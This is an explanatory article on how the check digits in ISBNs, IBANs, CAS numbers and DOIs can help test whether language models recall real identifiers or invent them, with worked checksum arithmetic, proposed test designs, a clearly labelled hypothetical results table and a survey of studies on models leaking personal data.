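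Invalid ISBNs also play a part in deleting Wikipedia articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports on a rule, called G15, that lets an administrator delete certain AI-generated articles quickly. According to Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteer editors, G15 covers pages that only a language model could plausibly have written and that no human seems to have reasonably reviewed. Editors limited it to three relatively objective signs. Emma Roth lists them in The Verge as text addressed to the chatbot's user, nonsensical citations, and non-existent references, including "ISBNs with invalid checksums". The A.V. Club's *Read this* reproduces her list, and Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing places two of the signs under citations. Roth explains in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* that habits of style, such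 as many em dashes or frequent use of "moreover", are not enough by themselves.

One bad ISBN is fairly weak evidence that a model wrote a page, because it may be a typo. Editors can rule out many false alarms by checking when the number was added, since text from before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 is almost certainly human. Software faults can also produce citations that look invented. Between 2018 and 2023, a flaw in Wikipedia's visual editor led people to insert irrelevant medical papers by accident, and in 2020 a list of Disney television films cited an article about rat livers.

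Several ISBNs on one page are much more informative than one. If a model guessed five of them without calculating, the chance that all five would pass is 1 in 100,000. If they all pass, the numbers more likely came from recall, lookup or calculation, but that doesn't show that a human wrote the page.

Wikipedia has since largely prohibited using language models to write or rewrite article text, according to its page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content as of June 2026. Once a user has an established history of AI use, other editors may revert that user's changes to existing pages without reviewing each one. An invalid ISBN can therefore lead to an editor's other work, as long as someone asks how it got there. When his tool flagged articles, Schindler contacted the people who had added the text to ask them.

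### Requests for books that do not exist

Librarians see the same problem in requests that don't include an ISBN. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that people had been asking his library for non-existent books since the release of GPT-3.5 in late 2022. The requests increased in the summer of 2025, after special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a reading list made with AI. The list credited invented titles to real authors, and the freelancer who produced it admitted he had not checked it.

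If a reader has only an author and a title, the librarian has no checksum to test. If the reader also has an ISBN from a chatbot, a failed check is a quick warning, but if the number passes, the librarian still has to search the catalogue. The search may find a real book under that number, which the reader may mistake for a different edition of a book that doesn't exist.

### A rate that nobody seems to have published

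No one appears to have published a measurement of how often language models produce valid ISBNs. Schindler says that models "often" fail to generate correct checksums "for now", but gives no rate. An early review, *ChatGPT not Useful as a Tool to Streamline Library Cataloguing Processes*, found that ChatGPT could write library catalogue records but made errors that would take cataloguers extra time.

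Research on journal references suggests that a single figure for ISBNs would be misleading. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabrication rates ranging from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate across all responses, but it answered only about half the time. If a model answers half the questions and 10% of all its responses are fabricated, then 20% of its answers are fabricated, so a test has to report refusals separately.

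A test of ISBN recall could use 1,000 real books and 200 invented ones. The real books would be split into five bands of 200 by how many libraries hold them, a rough proxy for how often the title and number appear in training text. Each band needs the same mix of publication years, because otherwise an effect of age could be mistaken for an effect of popularity. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of invented citations rose steadily with publication year and reached 98.75% for 2025. Using books from 1970 to 2006 would make it possible to test both the 10-digit and 13-digit forms of the ISBN.

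Each question would name the author, title, publisher and year to identify the edition. The tester would remove books with shared or misprinted ISBNs and books from the smallest publishers. A seven-digit registrant number leaves only ten publication numbers, so a model that knows the prefix could guess the right one 1 time in 10. The invented titles would have the same publishers and years as the real ones, and the tester would search a catalogue to check that none of them exists.

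All 1,200 questions would use the same wording and allow the model to decline. The tester would turn off search, code execution and written reasoning, including hidden reasoning, for the reasons given for card numbers. The tester would ask for the thirteen-digit form first, then for the ten-digit form in a new conversation.

A program should then score each answer as valid or invalid, and a catalogue lookup should check whether each valid number has been issued and belongs to the right book. Numbers of other editions of the right book would get a separate mark. A language model should not be the judge. In *GhostCite*, thirteen models with search and reasoning switched on classified 100 references, half of them valid, and averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model reached 56%, but only by rejecting nearly everything, including 88% of the valid references.

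A guessed ISBN with a valid check digit will sometimes belong to a real book. US publishers alone had registered over 39 million ISBNs by 2020, and only 200 million payloads begin with 978-0 or 978-1. Very roughly, one valid guess in five might match an issued number. The true figure could be higher because other countries share those two groups, or lower because some American numbers begin with 979-8.

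### A made-up result

Suppose the model answers 160 of the 200 questions about invented books, and 24 of its numbers are valid, including five that belong to real books. The share of guesses that pass is then g = 24/160 = 0.15, a little above the 0.10 expected from blind guessing. The table shows results for the real books, also hypothetical, with recall estimated as r = (v − g)/(1 − g), where v is the share of answers that are valid.

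| Band | Answers | Valid | Issued | Correctly matched | r | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (most widely held) | 195 | 145 | 137 | 128 | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.77 |
| 2 | 190 | 93 | 76 | 66 | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| 3 | 180 | 50 | 31 | 22 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 170 | 33 | 13 | 5 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.15 |
| 5 (least widely held) | 165 | 23 | 6 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |

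For the first band, v is 145/195 = 0.744, which gives r = 0.594/0.85 = 0.70. About 94% of the valid answers in that band come from recall, compared with about 27% in the fourth band. The control matters because the textbook value g = 0.10 would give 4% recall in the fifth band, where the model got no books right.

Over all five bands, the estimate is about 246 recalled numbers, compared with 221 that are matched to the correct book. Another 42 answers are real ISBNs of other books. In the control, 5 of 160 guesses matched a real book by luck. At that rate, about 20 of the roughly 654 guesses about real books would do the same. The other 22 of these 42 answers are probably ISBNs that the model remembered but attached to the wrong title.

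The estimates are weakest at the bottom of the table, where the intervals include zero, and scoring both forms of the number would help most there. If g fell to about 1 in 110 and the model recalled both forms of the ISBNs it knows, the standard error in the fourth band would shrink from about 0.05 to 0.02. A true recall rate of 5% would then be barely distinguishable from zero.

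## IBANs: a strong checksum on numbers a model should rarely know

Most bank account numbers are private, like card numbers, so a language model should be able to recall few of them. The international bank account number (IBAN) also has a much stricter checksum than a card number or an ISBN.

### The parts and the arithmetic

An IBAN starts with a two-letter country code and two check digits. The rest is the national account number, which includes a code for the bank and can have up to 30 characters. Each country sets a fixed length. ISO (2020), the international standards body, explains that a single worldwide account numbering system was impractical, so the standard lets banks keep their national numbers and adds four characters in front. Swift, which runs the network that banks use for payment messages, lists 87 national formats in its *IBAN Registry* (2024), each with an example. Albania's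 is AL47 2121 1009 0000 0002 3569 8741.

To test an IBAN, a program moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with two digits, from A = 10 to Z = 35. AL47 becomes 102147, and the whole specimen becomes

212110090000000235698741102147

The IBAN passes if dividing this number by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. The division can be done in steps, as in long division. The first row of the table shows the first nine digits, and each later row shows the previous remainder followed by the next seven digits.

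| Number | Remainder after division by 97 |
| --- | --- |
| 212110090 | 93 |
| 930000002 | 86 |
| 863569874 | 20 |
| 201102147 | 1 |

The final remainder is 1, so the specimen passes. To create the check digits, a bank writes 00 in their place, finds the remainder (here 51) and subtracts it from 98, which gives 47.

Because 97 is prime, the IBAN rule catches any error in a single digit and any swap of two different neighbouring digits, as the rule for ten-digit ISBNs does.

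### How often a guess passes

A guessed IBAN passes the checksum about 1 time in 97, because only one of the 97 possible remainders is acceptable. No one seems to have measured this for IBANs, but there is a good measurement for a similar scheme. Behjati, Arisholm and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Test Data Generation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a small network on artificial records from a test version of Norway's population register and had it write new ones. Norwegian identity numbers begin with a date of birth and end in two check digits, each with a modulus of 11, so a guess should pass 1 time in 121. The network wrote 20,772 different numbers, of which 169 were valid. Guessing would give about 172, so the network had not learned the checksum. It had learned the format rules almost perfectly, since another 20,497 numbers failed only because of the check digits.

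Some countries have their own check digits inside the national account number, which can lower the pass rate further. In the Albanian specimen, 212 is the bank, 1100 is the branch and the 9 after them is a national check digit. The weights for the seven digits before it are 9, 7, 3, 1, 9, 7 and 3:

2×9 + 1×7 + 2×3 + 1×1 + 1×9 + 0×7 + 0×3 = 41

The check digit brings the total to the next multiple of 10, so it is 9. A completely random guess passes both tests about 1 time in 970. But all customers of a branch share these eight digits, so a model that has learned them from one account gets the national check digit right for every other account there. Its guesses therefore still pass both tests 1 time in 97. Norway's national check digit is more useful because it normally covers the whole account number. Its modulus is 11, which lowers the pass rate to about 1 in 1,070.

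Portugal's two national check digits don't make the IBAN test any stricter. They also use a modulus of 97, so every valid Portuguese account number leaves the same remainder, and the IBAN check digits are always 50. A model can easily learn to start with PT50. The remaining digits then pass the IBAN test exactly when they pass the national one, so a random guess passes both 1 time in 97, not 1 in 9,409.

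A valid IBAN must also match its country's format. *IBAN Validation API V4 Documentation*, from a company that sells account checks, gives the example US64SVBKUS6S3300958879, which passes the modulus-97 test even though the United States does not use IBANs.

### When a valid number is bad news

If a model gives a valid ISBN for a book, it is more likely to have recalled the right one, which is what the reader wanted. But if the model is asked for a private person's IBAN, a correct answer is the worst outcome because it reveals that person's account number.

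| Status of the number | ISBN given for a book | IBAN given for a private person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid | Wrong | Probably invented and harmless |
| Valid but never issued | Wrong | Invented and mostly harmless |
| Issued to someone else | Wrong, but easy to mistake for right | A stranger's account number, possibly from the training data |
| Correctly matched | Right | Probably a leak of private data |

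People disagree about how bad it is to expose a stranger's number. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, describes an argument by Kim and colleagues that randomly disclosing personal information without linking it to anyone does not necessarily put privacy at risk. On this view, a leak matters when a person's name makes the model more likely to produce that person's number.

That seems too lenient when someone can act on the number. In an MIT Technology Review article reprinted by Monitor as *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, Eileen Guo describes a Reddit user who got calls for about a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith. Google's generative AI had reportedly given them the user's number, apparently matching it to the wrong people. A real IBAN under the wrong name could similarly send a payment to a stranger.

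### Innocent explanations for a valid IBAN

The simplest explanation is luck, which even a strict checksum does not rule out when recall is rare. If a model recalled only 1 in 1,000 of the IBANs it wrote, about 9% of the valid ones would come from recall. For Norwegian IBANs, which have the extra check digit, the share would be about half.

Some of the recalled numbers will be published examples. Swift publishes one for each country, and explanations of the IBAN often use GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, an account at a fictitious British bank. Programmers copy such numbers into manuals and test code, so a model may have seen them many times. A model that writes one has recalled a valid IBAN without exposing anyone. A tester can remove the well-known examples by comparing the output with a list, but test-data software also generates valid numbers that no list includes.

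Other recalled numbers are real accounts that charities and companies publish on donation pages and invoices so that people will pay into them. A tester could therefore measure recall of IBANs without involving private people, by asking for the donation accounts of real charities and using invented charities as the control.

The model may also have calculated the check digits, which takes only four short divisions when it can write out the steps. It seems less likely to manage this without writing them out than it would for a card number, because the modulus is 97 rather than 10.

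These explanations are hard to rule out because no open registry lists private accounts. Swift registers only national IBAN formats, and normally only the bank that runs an account can confirm that it exists. A web search may find a charity's IBAN, but searching for a number that might be private sends it to another company. The checksum is therefore often the only test available offline.

### How much of the personal data is real

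Without a registry, researchers can still search for the number in a model's training data if that data is public. None of the studies below gives a figure for IBANs, but several distinguish real phone numbers and email addresses from invented ones.

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested seven small, fairly old open models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. In runs of 5,000 prompts, one of these models, GPT-Neo-1.3B, wrote an average of 939 different phone numbers, of which 15 were in the Enron emails. For email addresses, the figures were 1,632 and 27. The counts of matches are lower bounds on what the model recalled, because other numbers and addresses it wrote could be real and come from elsewhere in the training data.

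Phone numbers have no check digit. If they had a single one, and the other 924 numbers were all guesses, about 92 of the guesses would have passed, and the 15 real numbers would have made up 14% of the numbers that passed. With check digits like those of an IBAN, only about 10 guesses would have passed, and the real numbers would have made up 60%.

Larger models produced a higher share of real data. In one setting, 0.3% of the email addresses from the smallest model were real, compared with 7.5% from the largest, which had 6 billion parameters. Repetition had an even larger effect. Across all runs, the models produced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. If the same pattern holds for IBANs, the ones a model has memorized will mostly be specimens and published accounts. A private IBAN could still be at risk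 if its owner put it in an email signature or on every invoice, and those emails or invoices ended up online.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* found mostly invented data. In the older *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), however, 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information really did, according to a search of a large reference collection. These outputs came from an attack meant to make a model reproduce its training text, so recall was much more common among them. The study also counted whole outputs, while Makhlouf and colleagues counted each different number once. A number's format alone is therefore weak evidence of a leak in ordinary use, but much stronger evidence when the model is already reproducing training text.

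In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested Pythia-6.9b, an open model, on 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from its training data. Given the text that preceded each one, the model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that this kind of test overstates memorization because the preceding text often reveals the answer. They tested older multilingual models in 32 languages. The models got phone numbers right only when the prompt already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed by one or two digits. When the models were asked for contact details without such hints, fewer than 1% of the numbers and addresses they wrote were real.

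An IBAN's check digits give some protection against this problem. If a model changes one digit while copying an IBAN from its prompt, the result always fails the check. But a prompt that contains the complete number doesn't test recall, because the model can copy it.

Results for one newer model family are more reassuring. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found no personal information in the outputs that Google classified as memorized, even though the detector used was broad and often gives false alarms. The rate may still be above zero, since the report says only that it was too low to detect.

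### Checksums in privacy tools

Privacy tools mostly use checksums to reduce false alarms. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that replaces personal data in a user's message with realistic fakes before the message goes to a chatbot, then restores the originals in the reply. The program treats a 16-digit string as a card number only if it passes the Luhn test, which removes many serial numbers and tracking codes. A similar test for American bank routing numbers cuts false alarms about tenfold. On test messages written by Claude Sonnet, the program missed 2.4% of card numbers and raised no false alarms for them. Jathanna does not explain the misses. One possible reason is that Sonnet made up a card number with a wrong check digit.

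The replacement card and routing numbers are valid, so anyone who later finds one in a chat log can't tell from the checksum that it is fake. The same is true of the card numbers planted in *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), which tested whether teams of AI agents pass on private data. *AgentLeak* used valid numbers so that they would trigger detectors that look for correct formats. In a separate test of the detectors, searching for planted markers and known formats found only 18% of the leaks, and adding a language model as a judge raised this to 93%. Most leaks were paraphrases, which have no checksum to test.

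In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) instead planted invalid numbers, so that none could belong to a real person. The fake Swiss social security numbers have wrong check digits, and the fake IBANs start with CH00. The usual method gives only check digits from 02 to 98, so a bank that follows it would never issue such an IBAN. A modulus-97 test alone still accepts about 1 in 97 of them, because 00 and 97 leave the same remainder. The fake records contain no phone numbers, since a random one might reach a real subscriber. A leak detector that required a correct check digit would have missed every social security number in this experiment.

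Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, avoid this problem. Under their labelling guide, a number counts as a card number if the text presents it as one, even if it fails its checksum. They argue that a separate program can apply the rules more reliably afterwards, because the rules vary by country and change over time. They also argue that users may still want to see partly masked numbers.

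This is a reasonable choice, because a privacy filter serves a different purpose from a recall test. A failed check is good evidence that a model guessed, but a person who mistypes a real account number has still revealed nearly all of it. A strict checksum also makes the typo easier to correct. If one of the Albanian specimen's 26 digits were wrong, there would be 234 ways to change a single digit, and only about three of the results would pass, including the true number.

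A method that relies on context can also miss identifiers. The guide left out 756.0754.6599.08, which has the format of a Swiss social security number, because nothing in the sentence identified it. A checksum test would have missed it too, because its last digit should be 7.

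## CAS numbers: one check digit and many other names for the same substance

A model's recall of CAS numbers is easier to test than its recall of bank account numbers, because CAS numbers are public and free databases list many of them. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, gives every substance in its registry a number, which manufacturers, regulators and Wikipedia publish next to the substance's name. The number has one check digit, which is a rather weak test. But chemists can also describe the same substance by a name, a formula or a structure written as text, and a program can test whether a model's descriptions agree.

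### The check digit and its blind spots

A CAS number has up to ten digits in three groups: two to seven digits, then two digits, then a single check digit. According to CAS, each number designates only one substance and has no chemical significance.

CAS publishes the check-digit rule with 107-07-3 as its example. The last digit of the payload gets the weight 1, the one to its left 2, and so on. The check digit is the last digit of the total. For water, 7732-18-5, the sum is

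8×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×4 + 7×5 + 7×6 = 105

so the check digit is 5. For aspirin, 50-78-2, it is

8×1 + 7×2 + 0×3 + 5×4 = 42

so the check digit is 2.

The longest numbers use all the weights from 1 to 9, and some of these share a factor with 10, so some single-digit errors pass the check. At weight 5, changing a digit by an even amount changes the total by a multiple of 10. The second digit of water's number, 7732-18-5, has this weight, so 7132-18-5 also passes, as do the versions with 3, 5 or 9 in that place. At weights 2, 4, 6 and 8, the rule misses a change of exactly 5. Of the 63 possible single-digit errors in water's number, 7 pass, whereas both ISBN rules catch every single-digit error. Changing the 7 in aspirin's number to a 2 gives 50-28-2, the number of the hormone estradiol.

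The rule is better at catching swaps. Neighbouring weights differ by 1, so it catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits in the payload, but it misses a swap of the last payload digit with the check digit if the two differ by 5.

An invented CAS number has a 1 in 10 chance of passing the check, and one that passes may well belong to a real substance. The format rule in de Jong's open-source validator doesn't allow the first digit to be zero, which leaves just under a billion possible payloads. LIMSWiki's *CAS Registry Number* puts the registry at more than 204 million substances, so at least one payload in five is in use. CAS generally assigns numbers in sequence, so the share is probably higher among the shorter numbers that a model would imitate.

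It is hard to confirm that a CAS number was never issued. *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021* describes a free lookup service with nearly 500,000 substances, roughly 1 in 400 of those registered, so a number missing from it may still be real. CAS also withdraws numbers, and *Reporting Chemical Data in the Environmental Sciences* warns that published data may contain deprecated or deleted ones.

### Copying numbers from safety data sheets

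The measurements published so far cover copying CAS numbers from documents. In *Large language model-based screening of substances and their composition* (May 2026), Lee, Lee and Lee measured how well ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the safety data sheets of 59 air fresheners and cleaning products. The sheets contained 301 entries, and an answer counted as correct only if the CAS number and both ends of the concentration range matched. On F1, which combines precision with the share of entries found, Gemini scored 1.00 and ChatGPT 0.94. An earlier machine-learning system from a US company had similar precision but found only 70% to 73% of the entries.

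ChatGPT gave four wrong CAS numbers. One was 56539-66-3, which it gave for ethanol instead of 64-17-5. The weighted sum of the digits before the check digit is 153, which ends in 3, so the check digit is correct and a checksum would not have caught the error. The number belongs to 3-methoxy-3-methylbutan-1-ol, a solvent used in air fresheners. The model may have taken it from elsewhere in the sheet or recalled it from training. Looking up the number and comparing the result with the word "ethanol" would have caught the error.

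Nobody seems to have published how often a model recalls the right CAS number when given only the substance's name, so evidence about recall has to come from the other ways of identifying a substance.

### Six descriptions of aspirin

| Description | Aspirin |
| --- | --- |
| Trivial name | aspirin |
| Systematic name | 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid |
| SMILES | CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O |
| Formula | C9H8O4 |
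| Mass | 180.16 |
| CAS number | 50-78-2 |

The systematic name follows the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) and describes the structure in words. SMILES writes the structure as a line of text. Each letter here is an atom, and lowercase letters are atoms in an aromatic ring such as benzene. Brackets enclose side branches, an equals sign is a double bond, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. SMILES usually omits hydrogen atoms, because software can work out how many each atom needs.

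Some of these descriptions determine others, so they are redundant in the same way as a check digit. Counting the atoms in the SMILES string gives the formula (nine carbons, eight hydrogens and four oxygens), and adding up their atomic weights gives the mass.

| Comparison | What the program needs |
| --- | --- |
| Systematic name with SMILES | Naming rules |
| SMILES with formula | A count of atoms |
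| Formula with mass | Atomic weights |
| Trivial name with structure | A database |
| CAS number with any other description | A database |

The first comparison can use OPSIN, a free program that converts a systematic name into a structure by rule. Müller (2025), in *How to crack a SMILES*, cites a precision of over 99.8% for OPSIN. His tool, MoleculeResolver, queries up to nine services, all of which except OPSIN look up the identifier in a database.

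The program should compare structures rather than spellings. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one molecule can have several valid systematic names, so a model may be right without matching the name in a database. One molecule can also have several SMILES strings, which software converts to a standard form before comparing them.

Formula and mass are weaker tests than structure. If a model puts aspirin's side group in a different place on the ring, it describes another substance with the same formula and mass. The tester also has to specify which mass to give, because aspirin's average molecular mass differs from 180.04, the mass of a molecule made only of the most common isotopes.

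Many chemical claims can be checked without a database. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a checker that tries the least demanding test first. It settled 41% of the checkable claims by their syntax, 49% by looking up the substance in a database and 10% from tables of reference values.

### The same molecule under two names

A model may know a substance even if it gives descriptions that disagree, as the results in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, October 2026) suggest. Saadi and Wang asked seven open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters the same questions about 896 approved drugs, identifying each drug by its trivial name, its systematic name or its SMILES string. The questions included which condition the drug mainly treats and whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, which anyone who can read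 the structure can answer. The table gives accuracy for three of the models.

| Model | Condition, from name | Condition, from SMILES | Benzene ring, from name | Benzene ring, from SMILES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 38.8% | 2.1% | 76.7% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 1.2% | 65.5% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 43.5% | 0.9% | 71.0% | 84.3% |

The other four models showed the same pattern. ChemDFM's extra training in chemistry did not remove it. The scores for conditions are probably somewhat low because the grading required a phrase from an official list of diseases and counted paraphrases as wrong. But the same grading applied to every identifier, so it does not explain the gap.

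Saadi and Wang tested whether the models had failed to recognise the molecules. They showed each model a SMILES string and asked it to choose between the right name and a wrong one, three times with different wrong names. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B chose correctly all three times for 576 drugs. For those drugs, it named the right condition 42.7% of the time from the name and 4.0% from the SMILES string. Guessing would produce three correct choices 1 time in 8, so some of the 576 were luck. This matters more for the weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, which passed on only 240 drugs, perhaps 90 of them by luck.

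A stricter test required the model to write the name itself. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B correctly named 62 drugs. It then gave the right condition for 25 of them when given the name and for 2 when given the SMILES string. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a model can identify a molecule and recall a fact about it but fail to connect the two. Almost all of this evidence comes from the two chemistry models, since none of the others in this comparison could name more than seven drugs.

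Adding the trivial name to the SMILES prompt recovered 91.8% to 99.4% of the lost accuracy, but a model that ignored the SMILES string and read only the name would score the same. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers trained a small add-on for each molecule so that the model would respond to the SMILES string alone as it did when the name was there too. The average number of facts that ChemDFM-v2.0-14B could give from the SMILES string rose from 0.05 to 0.87 per drug, out of at most four. The training included no facts about the drug, so these must already have been in the model's weights.

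Saadi and Wang also paired a SMILES string with the name of a structurally similar drug and asked the models whether the two matched. The models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of the wrong names. The model with the highest rejection rate also rejected about a third of the correct names, so it was hardly better at telling correct names from wrong ones. Running a program is therefore a more reliable way to check whether a model's descriptions agree than asking the model.

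The study did not test CAS numbers. Its closest experiment used accession numbers from UniProt, a protein database, which also don't reveal what they identify. Four of five models gave a protein's official gene symbol at least 86% of the time when the prompt already contained it, but all five scored 0.0% when they had to work from the accession number. Models may do better with CAS numbers, which appear beside names on labels and in catalogues. The experiment also gave the number and asked for the symbol, whereas a recall test gives the name and asks for the number.

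### When a model knows the structure but can't write it

The models in that study were fairly small, and most dated from 2024. Newer models write structures better but still make many mistakes. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 simple questions. Given a trivial name, the models wrote the correct systematic name 44.5% to 78.8% of the time and the correct SMILES string 29.4% to 56.6% of the time. Yet the models that reasoned before answering got about 90% of the chemical property questions right.

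If we take the top score for each task and assume the errors are independent, both descriptions would be correct about 45% of the time. A test that required them to agree would fail more than half the substances, including many the model can describe well in words.

Some of these failures are errors in writing. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5 the SMILES strings of molecules added to a public database after the model's release, so it could have recalled few of them. GPT-5 turned 43.5% of the strings into correct systematic names. When it could list the atoms and the bonds between them instead, it was right 92.3% of the time. It had evidently read most of the structures correctly but often made mistakes in naming them.

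Formulas are shorter, and the best models rarely get them wrong. Polat and colleagues found errors in 1% of the formulas from GPT-5.5, 10% from Claude Sonnet 5, 20% from DeepSeek v4 Pro and 46% from Qwen3-235B. The pooled error rate rose from zero for well-known compounds to 58% for recent ones. When a model was wrong about a rare compound, it usually gave different formulas on different attempts. Flagging a compound when no formula appeared in more than two of eight attempts caught 86% of the errors on rare compounds. Repeating a question is therefore another easy way to test agreement, and it would work for CAS numbers too.

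### A test that asks for several identifiers

The test starts from trivial names, say those of 300 real drugs and 100 invented ones. The invented names should sound like drug names, for example by ending in -olol, as those of many beta blockers do. Invented systematic names would not work as a control, because any well-formed systematic name describes a structure, and a model can work out a correct SMILES string from it even if nobody has made the molecule.

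The tester asks for the CAS number, the systematic name, the SMILES string and the formula in four separate conversations, with search, code and written reasoning switched off. In a single conversation, the model could work out the formula by counting the atoms in the SMILES string it had just written, so the two would match even if the molecule was wrong.

A program then tests the CAS number's check digit, converts the systematic name and the SMILES string to structures, and compares the structures with each other and with the formula. It has to accept different ways of typing a formula. The extractor that Polat and colleagues used could not read the subscript numerals in Claude Haiku 4.5's formulas, so their checker missed nearly all of that model's errors. Finally, the program looks up the trivial name and the CAS number in a database.

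| Result | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Name and SMILES give one structure, and the database confirms it | The model knows the structure |
| Name and SMILES give one structure, but the database has another | The model has confused two substances |
| The structures differ, and the formula fits only one | The other contains a writing error |
| The structures differ, and the formula fits neither | The model is guessing, or has made several errors |
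| The structure is right, but the CAS number is invalid | The model knows the substance but not its number |

Agreement between identifiers is much better evidence of what the model knows than disagreement. Two independent guesses will rarely describe exactly the same structure, and the results for the invented drugs show how often they do. Disagreement has too many possible causes to prove that the model doesn't know the substance, so the tester should score each identifier separately. The check digit is the only offline evidence for the CAS number, and the tester has to calculate the recall rate with the same formula as for ISBNs, using the invented drugs as the control.

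The database step also introduces errors. Müller notes that public databases sometimes confuse a compound with its salt or record the wrong three-dimensional arrangement, and that one structure can have several CAS numbers. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, says that a chemical name may have more than one number because the chemical exists in several forms. Choosing drugs with a single well-defined form avoids much of this confusion, and Saadi and Wang removed salts and mixtures from their list for a similar reason. Requiring several databases to agree also helps, but it leaves fewer substances with an answer.

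The tester should also switch off any automatic correction, for the same reason as with ISBNs. MoleculeResolver, for example, has a function that replaces digits in a faulty CAS number with their neighbours on the keyboard until the check digit fits.

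## DOIs: no general check digit, but structure and a registry

Every CAS number has a check digit, but no free database lists all the numbers issued. DOIs, the identifiers publishers give to journal articles and other scholarly works, have no standard check digit, but anyone can look up a DOI for free. Some publishers also build dates, check digits or whole ISBNs into their DOIs, and a program can test those parts without a lookup.

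### Prefix, suffix and resolution

A DOI has a prefix and a suffix, separated by a slash. In 10.2196/52935, the prefix is 10.2196, where 10 marks the string as a DOI and 2196 is the code of JMIR Publications, a publisher of medical journals. The publisher chose the suffix, 52935. According to the International DOI Foundation's *Numbering*, a suffix can have any length and contain any printable character, so the format rules exclude almost no suffixes, and even 10.2196/banana has the correct form.

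Looking up a DOI is called resolution. According to Dublin Core, entering a DOI on the system's website returns the work's current web address. The DOI stays the same when that address changes, even if another publisher takes over the journal. A program that compares the prefix with a journal's current publisher will therefore flag some valid DOIs as wrong.

DOIs deliberately have no general check digit. The International DOI Foundation's *Considerations about the Use of Check Digits in DOI Names* explains that publishers can put an existing identifier into a DOI without altering it, that a checksum could slow down lookups, and that internet protocols already correct transmission errors. Agencies that register DOIs can still add their own check. EIDR, a registry for films and television programmes, adds a check character computed from the suffix alone.

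### Two check digits in a Lancet DOI

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) cites a *Lancet* article with the DOI 10.1016/S0140-6736(26)00603-3. The suffix is a Publisher Item Identifier, a 17-character code (not counting punctuation) that Elsevier and four scientific organisations adopted in 1996, according to *Publisher Item Identifier*.

| Part | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| S | a serial, such as a journal |
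| 0140-6736 | the ISSN, which identifies *The Lancet* |
| 26 | the year |
| 00603 | the article |
| 3 | a check character for the whole code |

The ISSN has its own check digit. Debian's *CheckDigits::M11_001*, the manual page of a program that computes check digits, gives the same rule for ISSNs as for ten-digit ISBNs. The first seven digits get the weights 8 down to 2:

0×8 + 1×7 + 4×6 + 0×5 + 6×4 + 7×3 + 3×2 = 82

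The next multiple of 11 is 88, so the check digit is 6, as printed.

No official formula for the last character of the code seems to be openly available, but one can be inferred from examples. The weights are the prime numbers, starting with 2 at the right. The number 11 is left out because an error in a digit with that weight would not change the remainder.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
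| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 53 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 37 | 31 | 29 | 23 | 19 | 17 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The products add up to 1059, which leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 11, and the last character is 3. A remainder of 10 becomes an X. The same formula works for four other articles:

| Code without its last character | Sum | Remainder | Last character |
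| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S0895-7177(00)00291 | 1661 | 0 | 0 |
| S0002-9378(23)00234 | 1011 | 10 | X |
| S0140-6736(20)30183 | 995 | 5 | 5 |
| S0140-6736(97)11096 | 1232 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong formula would match all five by chance about 1 time in 160,000. Trying many formulas makes a false match more likely, but this one is very probably right.

The two check digits are a weaker test of recall than they seem. Every article in *The Lancet* has the same ISSN, so a model that has seen a few of them gets the first check digit right without recalling the specific article, as it would with the branch code in an Albanian IBAN. It can also copy the year from the rest of the reference. Only the last character depends on the article number, so a guess passes about 1 time in 11.

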